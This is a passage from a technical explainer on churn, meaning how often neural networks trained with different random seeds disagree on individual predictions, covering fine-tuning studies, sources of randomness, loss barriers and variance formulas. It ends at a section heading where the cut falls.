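
Zhou and colleagues first tested RoBERTa-large with five seeds. The published version of their study appeared in December 2025 with Bui as first author. It covers ten seeds, twelve tasks and a second model, Llama 3.2 3B. The tasks come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. The study measures consistency, the share of items to which two fine-tuned copies of a model give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of seeds. Churn is 100% minus consistency. The table shows seven of the tasks. The published paper reports spread as "variance", but the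 formula is for standard deviation.

| Task | RoBERTa-large: accuracy | Churn | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 95.6% ± 0.6 | 3.2% | 96.8% ± 0.3 | 1.7% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 92.0% ± 0.1 | 4.4% | 89.4% ± 0.1 | 3.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 83.1% ± 7.4 | 13.2% | 72.5% ± 1.6 | 18.9% |
| WiC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 68.6% ± 2.8 | 19.6% | 68.7% ± 1.6 | 14.1% |
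| MultiRC (is an answer about a passage correct?) | 76.5% ± 13.3 | 25.4% | 80.1% ± 0.6 | 13.3% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version (does one text follow from another?) | 72.9% ± 16.7 | 30.0% | 68.7% ± 2.8 | 28.3% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 73.0% ± 16.8 | 35.1% | 84.2% ± 5.2 | 13.2% |

RoBERTa's results on MultiRC, RTE and COPA need careful interpretation because a standard deviation of 13 to 17 points means that some runs learned the task much better than others, and a good run must disagree with a bad one. Llama's result on MultiRC shows hidden instability more clearly because accuracy barely changed between runs, but two runs still differed on more than one in eight answers.

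One bad run can change measured churn considerably. In the five-seed version of the study, RoBERTa's churn on BoolQ was 5.2% and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With ten seeds, the figures were 13.2% and 7.4 points. A single collapsed run among the ten would be enough to cause increases of about this size. The training set-up also matters. On RTE, which is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, RoBERTa's churn was 9% in the GLUE experiment, where average accuracy was 85%, but 30% in the SuperGLUE experiment.

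The lowest consistency measured in the study was 64.9%, for RoBERTa on COPA. This is far above the 20% agreement in the study's opening example, which is only an illustration.

Tasks with more training data tended to have higher consistency, but the correlation was only 0.43. With about a dozen tasks, a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance.

### The same gap in models from 2026

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text classifier with 395 million weights to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Models trained with four different seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9% on 1,065 test items, a difference of about one item, but changing the seed altered 9.5% of the decisions, or about 100. In another run, they replaced about a fifth of the training labels with plausible wrong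 ones. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points and 13.9% of decisions changed, only about 1.5 times as many as with a new seed alone. Without the seed comparison, someone could easily have attributed all of those changes to the bad labels.

Churn was much lower in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, where the task was to pick the one true statement about a photograph. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was wrong on about 4% of items, and copies that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 test items. Even this much variation made extra training data falsely appear to help. With the original seed, errors fell from 49 to 35 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 items, but with three new seeds, errors averaged about 40 at both sizes.

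Changing the seed can also change accuracy. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a mixed test of mathematics, common sense and logic. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so part of the drop may be due to answers that didn't follow the format. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that turned out to be smaller than the difference between seeds.

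Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Zhou and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama, and they suggest in the published paper that it may explain why Llama's accuracy varied less than RoBERTa's on most tasks. The Greek result shows that LoRA doesn't guarantee stable accuracy. LoRA didn't reliably prevent churn either. Llama's predictions changed less between seeds than RoBERTa's on eight of the twelve tasks and more on the other four. The two models also differ in size and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method.

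### Repeating the pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments usually start from one pretrained model, so they don't capture variation from pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten complete pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds at each size, except in two runs of the largest model, where training had briefly become unstable.

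To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On two sets of school-level science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions and differ on 37.5%. That is far more churn than most fine-tuned classifiers show, but these models were small, had no training on the specific task, and got many questions wrong.

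The early peak in agreement seems odd because the models were still poor predictors at that point. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, offer an explanation using the same family of models. They trained five seeds per size and measured the KL divergence between the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). All the models began by giving every token nearly the same probability. By about step 256 of training they had become more alike, because each had learned how common each token is and made little use of the surrounding text. They then learned to use context in different ways, and their predictions diverged until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again. The models became better predictors throughout training, even while they were diverging.

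### Do larger models disagree less?

Evidence on whether larger models vary less between seeds is mixed. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiment, runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how strongly each run attends to different parts of a text. Agreement between a run and the average of the other runs of the same size rises from 0.78 at 14 million weights to 0.95 at 160 million, then levels off at 0.94 at 410 million. But runs with similar internal behaviour may still give different answers.

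In the most direct test of how answers change with the seed, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of the language model BERT with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times (*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*). The table gives their results on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The error rates are sums of the components they report.

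| Size of BERT | Error rate | Disagreement, new fine-tuning seed only | Disagreement, new pretraining seed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 23.2% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 21.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 18.7% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 16.1% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

The largest model made over a third fewer errors than the smallest, but its runs disagreed with each other almost as often. As the model grew, the pretraining seed mattered less and the fine-tuning seed mattered more. The disagreement percentages match twice the variance in correctness that Zhong and colleagues report, so they appear to count only items that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. If so, true churn would be somewhat higher, because two runs can also choose different wrong answers.

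Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning seeds caused two to eight times as much variance in individual answers as pretraining seeds. But a model's general tendencies seem to depend more on its pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 11 billion weights with three seeds each and scored them on 32 human-like biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models that shared their pretraining had more similar bias scores than models that shared their fine-tuning data, and the seed added little variation. Each score is an average over many prompts, so individual answers could vary much more across seeds than the scores do.

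Large models are expensive to pretrain even once. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models trained from scratch with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 design, but compares them by their benchmark results. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the saved models were not public in early 2025, so outsiders could not compare their answers item by item. The item-level evidence on repeated pretraining therefore comes from models of at most a few hundred million weights, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The fine-tuning studies also don't show how much pretraining itself reduces churn, because they have no matching models trained without pretraining.

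### Which predictions change most often?

Across all five datasets in the 2021 image experiment, wrong predictions were far more likely to change than correct ones. But many errors persist across seeds. In the HALDETECT experiment, each retrained model made about 40 errors. At each of three training-set sizes, the models trained with the three new seeds shared 23 to 27 errors. The remaining third or more of a model's errors disappeared with at least one of the other two seeds. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that most items were always right or always wrong across runs, with a sizeable minority in between.

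Examples near a decision boundary are likely candidates for that minority, but the high surrogate churn on ImageNet suggests that near-ties may not be the whole explanation.

Rare cases are also less stable, at least in language models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs converged well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the runs were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Agreement between fine-tuned models also falls on unusual test examples. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports over 90% agreement on nearly all the GLUE tasks it covers, and only one or two points less when the pretraining seed also differed. On trick examples, where two sentences share many words but one doesn't follow from the other, agreement was 88% with the same pretraining seed and 82% with different ones.

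There is only indirect evidence that predictions change more often on mislabelled examples. Zhong and colleagues checked the labels of items that their smallest model almost always got right and their largest almost always got wrong. On MNLI, 9% of these labels were wrong and 17% were debatable, compared with 5% each among other items. This comparison was between model sizes, not seeds. Khan and Misri's classifier was wrong on 39.9% of the items whose labels a second language model disputed and on 12.2% of the rest. Wrong predictions change more often, so predictions on disputed items probably do too, but neither study measured churn separately on such items.

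A new seed can also shift the predictions for a whole class. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's logic test, the model classified statements as true, false or unknown. In one configuration, changing only the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%. It labelled many of them "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two classes stayed the same.

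## Which sources of randomness matter, and why do tiny ones suffice?

In long training runs of deep networks, any single source of randomness usually causes about as much churn as all the sources together. Changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can store causes almost as much, because training amplifies small differences. In shorter runs and simpler networks, the sources differ more in how much churn they cause, and the starting weights often matter most.

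### Varying one source at a time

Experimenters measure how much churn a source causes by training many copies of a network that differ only in that source's seed. If three seeds control the starting weights, the order of the examples and the data augmentation, runs (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1) differ only in their starting weights. Rounding on a graphics processor (GPU) has no seed, so Summers and Dinneen kept the GPU library in its repeatable mode while they tested the other sources. To test the library, they fixed every seed and switched its normal mode back on.

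Each row of this table covers 100 training runs of a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10. Each run lasted 500 epochs (passes through the training data), and the average accuracy was about 90%.

| What differed between runs | Churn | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| Order of the examples | 10.6% | 0.25 |
| Data augmentation | 10.7% | 0.23 |
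| GPU library | 10.5% | 0.22 |
| All four | 10.7% | 0.26 |
| One bit of one weight | 10.6% | 0.21 |

If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, giving a combined standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The measured value was 0.26, hardly more than for any single source. The starting weights, which researchers most often blame for differences between runs, had no special role.

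A small language model gave the same result. Two runs disagreed on 17.3% of next-word predictions when only the starting weights varied, 17.3% when only dropout and similar random operations varied, and 17.4% when every source of randomness varied.

### Changing one bit of one weight

For the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen kept all the seeds the same and changed one randomly chosen weight before each run. They moved it to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

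One pair of networks that began training one bit apart differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three, when one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training, both were right on about 90% of test images, but networks in such pairs still disagreed on more than a tenth of the images.

These sources have similar effects because each changes the weights at least slightly, and training then amplifies the change until the networks differ about as much as two unrelated runs. Starting with a larger change therefore adds little further difference.

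Linear models, which have no hidden layers, don't amplify differences in this way. On CIFAR-10, one-bit changes altered none of a linear model's predictions, but new starting weights changed 0.5% of them, and varying all the sources of randomness changed 5.5%.

Adding one fully connected hidden layer was enough for a one-bit change to produce 23.4% churn, compared with 24.9% for all sources of randomness together. The amplification was weaker in some other simple networks. With a single convolutional hidden layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, one-bit changes produced 6.4% churn and all sources produced 12.7%. In a small network for handwritten digits, the figures were 0.30% and 0.56%. In an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, they were almost equal, at 20.6% and 20.7%.

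### Experiments in which the starting weights matter more

Bhojanapalli and colleagues got a different result when they fixed some sources of randomness and measured the remaining churn. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times per setting. To fix the data order, they stored the batches in advance with the augmentation already applied, so "data order" in the table covers both order and augmentation.

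| Fixed across runs | Still varying | Churn on an ordinary processor (CPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Starting weights and data order | 7.96% |
| Data order | Starting weights | 7.87% |
| Starting weights | Data order | 5.74% |
| Both | Nothing | 0% |

Changing only the starting weights caused nearly all the usual churn, and changing only the data order caused a little over 70% of it. With both fixed, runs on a CPU produced identical weights, but runs on a GPU diverged within 100 steps and ended with 3.7% churn. Hardware differences alone therefore caused less than half of the usual churn, whereas they caused practically all of it in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

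Besides the changing order of additions, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) mentions autotuning and atomic operations as reasons a GPU can give different results with identical seeds. With autotuning, a library tries several algorithms for the same calculation and keeps the fastest, which may differ next time. Atomic operations let many threads update one memory location safely, but in no guaranteed order. The effect on a single calculation is small. In one test, Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in an operation's output.

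Repeatable arithmetic removes these differences, as the CPU result shows, and so makes a run reproducible. But a borderline photograph gets the same label each time only because the experimenter has repeated the same random draw, so its label is no less arbitrary.

Apicella and colleagues also found that the starting weights played a larger role in some settings. They trained pools of 100 models, varying only the starting weights, only the data order, only dropout, or all three. They then kept the models in each pool whose accuracy was close to the best and measured the ambiguity of that set.

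For small networks with two hidden layers, trained on three tabular datasets, new starting weights usually gave the highest ambiguity, and varying everything gave about the same. Starting weights had this effect even though fewer models in their pools were accurate enough to keep, which on its own would tend to lower ambiguity. For a 20-layer network trained on two image datasets, ambiguity differed much less between sources. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

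### Why the experiments disagree

Training length explains part of the conflict. Jordan repeated the one-source experiment on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 runs per setting. After one epoch, varying a single source gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying starting weights, data order and augmentation together. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.38 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.45 points when all three did. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160.

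Jordan also multiplied one random weight by 1.001 before training. In short runs, this changed 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for entirely new seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% for the changed weight and 5.19% for new seeds. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. Small differences evidently need time to grow, so the size of the initial difference matters more when training is short.

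Training length alone probably doesn't explain why Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured low churn from GPU differences. In their experiment, those differences caused less than half as much churn as new seeds did. Even in Jordan's short runs, changing one weight caused more than four-fifths as much churn as new seeds.

The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, may also matter. Jordan cites Fort and colleagues, who found in 2019 that data order affected churn less than the starting weights did when the learning rate was below its best value. This difference seems to disappear in long runs. Summers and Dinneen cut their maximum learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1 and still measured 11.6% churn from data order and 11.7% from starting weights after 500 epochs.

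Short training and a low learning rate could together explain the tabular results. Going by the settings Apicella and colleagues report, with batches of 256, a run on their spoken-letter data took about 2,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, while a run on CIFAR-10 took about 17,600 steps at 0.1.

Their accuracy figures also suggest that starting weights still affected the tabular networks after training. Every run in the data-order and dropout pools began from the same weights. If training had erased the effect of those weights, these pools should have averaged about the same accuracy as the pools with varied starting weights. On a dataset of simulated waveforms, the shared-start pools averaged between 83.2% and 83.9%, while the varied-start pools averaged between 84.0% and 84.5%. On handwritten digits, the shared-start runs did slightly better than average.

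Training length and learning rate may not have caused the difference between the tabular and image results, because the two groups of experiments also used different networks and different kinds of data. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. Training length and learning rate also wouldn't explain a 2021 finding by Bouthillier and colleagues, which Jordan cites, that data order mattered more than the starting weights.

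### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer studies find that different sources have similar effects, although they often measure something other than churn. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of loss (the measure of error that training reduces) for language models with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens. It was 0.0082 when starting weights and data order both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. With just five models per setting, these estimates are too imprecise to rank the sources. But if the two contributed independently, varying both would give about 0.0105 rather than 0.0082.

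*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that starting weights and data order equally influenced results on test data that differed from the training data, but that neither affected accuracy on ordinary test data. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) studies models that predict missing connections in databases of facts. It reports comparable instability when starting weights, data order, dropout, GPU differences and the random choice of false facts used in training each varied alone and when they all varied together.

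Image generators are a partial exception. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures how much a standard quality score varies between training runs when only the starting weights, the data order or the random noise added at each training step changes. It reports that varying the noise alone produced 77% of the standard deviation seen when everything varied, compared with 67% for starting weights and 51% for data order. Most runs that differed only in data order had nearly identical scores, and a few bad runs caused most of the spread. In 24 further runs with all the seeds fixed, GPU differences did not account for the variation. The effects of the three sources still overlapped, since independent contributions of these sizes would have produced about 14% more spread than was seen when everything varied.

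### Copy a network, nudge one copy

One-source experiments show how much difference remains at the end of training, but not when the networks separated. Kwok and colleagues investigated the timing with a procedure that removes all other randomness:

1. Choose a network, with either random or pretrained weights.
2. Train it for a chosen number of steps.
3. Make two copies and slightly change the weights of one.
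4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and repeatable arithmetic.
5. Measure how different the two trained networks are.

Without a nudge, the two copies finish training identical, so any difference between them comes from the nudge and how training amplifies it. Kwok and colleagues applied the nudge either in a random direction or in the direction of one extra training step on a new batch. They expressed its size as a fraction of the size of the network's weights at random initialisation.

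Their main measure was the loss barrier. Two trained networks are two points in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss gives each point a height. One can blend the networks by averaging their weights in different proportions, which traces a straight line between the points. The barrier is the greatest height by which the loss along this line exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at its ends:

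$$B = \sup_{0<\alpha<1}\left[\ell\big(\alpha\theta_T + (1-\alpha)\theta_T'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta_T) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta_T')\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ and $\theta_T'$ are the final weights of the two copies, $\ell$ is the loss on the training data, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of the first copy in the blend. Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.13 and an equal blend has a loss of 1.5. The barrier is then at least 1.37, so the networks lie in separate valleys with a ridge between them. If the barrier is zero, researchers usually treat the networks as in the same valley. Kwok and colleagues estimated each barrier from 11 evenly spaced points along the line.

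In one experiment with a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for about 25,000 steps, changing the initial weights by as little as 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight by an amount well below GPU rounding differences was also enough.

This extreme sensitivity passed quickly. The same nudges caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps, or roughly a third of the first epoch. Halfway through training, only very large nudges, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, still caused a barrier.

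Kwok and colleagues call the early phase chaotic and name the effect after the butterfly effect in chaos theory. The analogy is limited, because simple models of chaotic systems predict that small differences grow exponentially, and in these networks neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier did.

Kwok and colleagues think it more likely that the barriers arise because the networks learned different functions than because they store the same function with their units in a different order. Swapping two internal units, along with their connections, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing its predictions, so a difference in order alone could create a barrier. To test this, they used an algorithm to reorder one copy's units to match the other's as closely as it could. The barriers did not fall, though a better algorithm might find a closer match.

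Some training choices made the early phase less sensitive. Barriers were smaller when the learning-rate warmup was ten times longer and when the network was wider and shallower. Combining the two reduced the barriers further but did not remove them. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the main text and the appendix describe them in opposite ways.

### Pretrained networks are usually more stable

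A pretrained network has already passed through this sensitive phase. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Nudges of up to 1% produced barriers that rounded to zero, even at the start of fine-tuning. When they swapped the two datasets, the barriers were at most 0.01. The same kind of network trained from random weights had much larger barriers.

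More pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. One was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On that task, the most pretrained version was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91%, compared with 84% for the least pretrained.

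Kwok and colleagues saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. An image model that had received extra training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as large as those of a model of the same size without that training. They suggest that a network can become too specialised in its pretraining data, which makes it brittle when the task changes. They didn't test this explanation directly, and averaged the fine-tuning results over only two runs.

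These results concern barriers rather than churn. In the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning experiment, a nudge of 0.001% left the final weights of the two copies 39.4 units apart, and a nudge a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. The size of the nudge therefore had little effect on how far apart the weights ended, although the two copies ended in the same valley.

### Does randomness late in training still matter?

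Summers and Dinneen also tested when randomness has its effect, and their result seems to contradict the idea of a short sensitive phase. They trained networks identically for some number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary for the rest of training. When the variation began after 50 of the 500 epochs, the spread in final accuracy was nearly as large as when it began at the start. Starting the variation later than that reduced the spread only gradually. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, small perturbations lost most of their effect if they were made after the first 0.5% of training.

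Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once and kept the rest of training identical, whereas Summers and Dinneen's networks received different randomness at every remaining step. When Kwok and colleagues compared the two approaches, a single change the size of one step's noise led to smaller barriers than continuing noise from the same point.

Continuing noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Kwok and colleagues cite experiments by Frankle and colleagues (2020) in which different batches and augmentation also stopped causing barriers after the first few epochs. The difference in how the two teams measured instability probably matters more. A zero barrier shows that two networks are in the same valley, but they can be at different points in it and label borderline examples differently.

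Linear models can disagree even though their loss has only one valley, which makes the barrier between any two copies zero. When Summers and Dinneen varied all the sources of randomness, linear models disagreed on 5.5% of test images. Even fewer changed predictions can produce a spread in accuracy. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points is only 20 images.

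Early differences may therefore determine which valley a network ends up in, while later noise determines where in the valley it stops. The later Jordan changed a single weight, the fewer predictions differed at the end of training, which is some evidence that timing affects churn as well as barriers. But Jordan changed the weight only once, and Summers and Dinneen reported their delayed-noise results only as a spread in accuracy, so it is still unclear how much churn continuing noise causes when it begins late in training.

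## Why can accuracy stay the same while individual predictions change?

Accuracy depends only on how many examples a network gets right. If a new seed makes a network wrong on 250 examples it used to get right, and right on 250 it used to get wrong, 500 predictions change but accuracy stays the same. In long training runs of ordinary image classifiers, these gains and losses nearly cancel. The seed affects the answers to different images almost independently and barely affects how good the network is overall.

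### How accuracy limits churn

Suppose that two models, A and B, label the same test set. Let $a$ be the share of examples that only A gets right and $b$ the share that only B gets right. On a further share $c$, both are wrong and choose different labels, and on a share $d$, both are wrong and choose the same label. Both are right on the rest. The two error rates and the churn are then

$$e_A = b + c + d, \qquad e_B = a + c + d, \qquad \text{Churn} = a + b + c$$

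Adding the error rates gives

$$e_A + e_B = a + b + 2c + 2d = \text{Churn} + c + 2d$$

Since $c$ and $d$ can't be negative, this proves the earlier claim that churn is at most the sum of the two error rates.

The difference between the error rates is $e_A - e_B = b - a$. Churn includes both $a$ and $b$, so it is at least as large as this difference. When the error rates are equal, this lower bound is zero, and models that make exactly the same mistakes reach it.

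The difference in accuracy depends only on $b - a$, so it can be tiny even when $a$ and $b$ are both large. In the ImageNet experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, for example, $a$ and $b$ were both about 4.5%, so they nearly cancelled.

The algebra does not require $a$ and $b$ to be so close. One run could be right in most of the disagreements, which would mean that its seed had produced a better network. Jordan's study, first posted in 2023, tested whether this happens.

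### Lucky seeds do not stay lucky

Jordan trained a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of three training lengths (4, 16 and 64 epochs), and tested 60,000 untrained networks. After 64 epochs, the best and worst runs still differed by 1.4 percentage points. The best runs passed 95% accuracy and made over 10% fewer errors than the average run. An engineer who saw only these scores might retrain many times and keep the best network.

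To check whether some networks were truly better than others, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every network on both. A truly better network should do better on each half. After short training, networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this relationship had almost disappeared. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

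Picking the best of many seeds by test accuracy is therefore a form of overfitting. The selected network happened to guess right on more of the borderline images in that test set, and this advantage disappears on new images.

### Nearly independent errors

Jordan also looked for this pattern in pairs of individual images. Let $\text{err}_i(h)$ be 1 if run $h$ gets image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Errors on two images are independent across runs if a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the other, which implies that their covariance is zero:

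$$\text{Cov}_h\left(\text{err}_i(h), \text{err}_j(h)\right) = 0$$

The two borderline images mentioned earlier had success rates of 36.2% and 60.7%. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the runs (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Of the test set's roughly 50 million pairs of images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points, and the two images in each of those pairs looked alike.

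Independent errors don't require every image to be equally hard. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, each image acts like a coin with its own bias, and the variance of the test error between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

An image adds nothing to this sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it adds the most if half the runs get it right. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

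A common textbook formula, $\text{err}(1-\text{err})/n$, overestimates the variance in test error between runs by a factor of about 2.5. It treats every image as equally likely to be misclassified, but most images have the same result in nearly every run and so contribute little to the variance.

### From the test set to the population

Any real difference in quality between the networks would appear in the small gap between 0.145 and 0.149. The distribution-wise variance measures such differences. It is the variance between runs in true error, which is the error on the whole population from which the test set came. Nobody can measure true error directly, but Jordan shows how to estimate its variance from a test set.

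The test error is an average of $n$ individual errors. Its variance has one part from each image's own variation and another from the covariances between images. If some runs are truly better than others, a run that gets one image right is slightly more likely to get the next one right too, so the covariances are positive on average. Jordan proves that the average covariance between two randomly drawn images equals the distribution-wise variance. Removing the images' own variation and rescaling therefore gives an unbiased estimate:

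$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}_h\left(\text{err}_S(h)\right) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Here $\text{err}_S(h)$ is the error of run $h$ on the test set $S$. For the 64-epoch runs, the estimated standard deviation in true error is 0.033 points, or about three mistakes in every 10,000 new images. The variance on the test set was about 20 times as large. Jordan found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where 1,000 runs of an 18-layer network had a standard deviation of 0.118 points in test-set error and an estimated 0.034 points in true error.

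Two networks of equal true accuracy can still give the same person different answers, so these results don't settle whether the instability is harmless.

### Why some variation on a test set is unavoidable

If nearly all seeds produce equally good networks, it may seem odd that test scores vary at all. Jordan explains the variation with class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues had described in 2021. It concerns the votes of many runs, not the confidence of a single network. Of the examples that a fraction $q$ of the runs assign to a class, a fraction $q$ must really belong to it:

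$$\Pr\left(y = c \,\middle|\, \Pr_h\left(h(x) = c\right) = q\right) = q$$

Suppose that, for each of 100 photographs, 30% of runs classify it as a cat and 70% as a dog. If the runs are calibrated, 30 of the photographs show cats and 70 show dogs. On average, a run mislabels 70% of the cats and 30% of the dogs, which makes 21 + 21 = 42 errors.

The same reasoning works for any split. With two classes, let $q$ be the share of runs that predict the first class. A fraction $q$ of these examples belong to that class, and runs get them wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining fraction $1-q$ belong to the other class, and runs get them wrong with probability $q$. The expected error is

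$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

For a single example, the result is either right or wrong, with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$ in one order or the other. Its variance between runs is therefore $q(1-q)$ whichever class is correct, which is exactly half the expected error. Averaging over all examples, the variance of individual results is half the error rate. Dividing by $n$ gives the part of the test-set variance that comes from individual examples, and adding the part that comes from real differences between runs gives

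$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\text{Var}_h\left(\text{err}_S(h)\right)\right] = \frac{\text{err}}{2n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\text{Var}_h\left(\text{err}(h)\right)$$

The last term nearly equals the distribution-wise variance. When this term is small, the variance in scores between seeds is approximately $\text{err}/(2n)$, so an engineer can estimate it after training only one network.

Jordan tested the short formula by dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways and training networks to tell the groups apart. The predicted standard deviations matched the measured ones closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The textbook formula's squared errors in predicting the variance were about 70 times as large as the short formula's.

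For more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance, $\text{err}/(nk)$, where $k$ is the number of classes. In Jordan's main experiment, with ten classes and 5.58% error, that limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points, half the measured value.

Calibration explains why test scores must vary between seeds, but it does not limit the distribution-wise variance, which is the variance in true accuracy. The evidence that true accuracy barely changes between seeds comes from the experiments.

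### A worked example with 500 disagreements

For a two-class network with 5% error on a test set of 10,000 examples, the formula gives a variance of 0.05/20,000, which is a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, or 16 examples.

If the runs are calibrated, two of them disagree on about 5% of the examples, which is 500. With two classes, exactly one run is right in each disagreement, and either is equally likely to be right because both come from the same training procedure. The difference between their scores is therefore like the difference between heads and tails in 500 coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. So the scores typically differ by only about 22 examples, or 0.22 percentage points. This agrees with the first calculation, because the difference between two independent scores has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of one, and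 $\sqrt{2}$ × 16 is about 22.

On a larger test set, the same rate of disagreement produces an even smaller chance gap in accuracy. With a million examples, the two runs would disagree on 50,000, but chance would typically separate their scores by only about 224 correct predictions, or 0.02 percentage points. Even real differences as small as the ones Jordan estimated would no longer be negligible by comparison.

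With more than two classes, only the disagreements in which one run is right count as coin tosses. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, each pair of runs had about 4,460 of these, so chance would typically make two runs' scores differ by about 67 images. The reported spread in accuracy corresponds to about 78. For their CIFAR-10 runs, the expected difference is 22 images and the reported spread corresponds to 16. With only ten runs per dataset, mismatches of this size are unsurprising.

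### Using disagreement to estimate error

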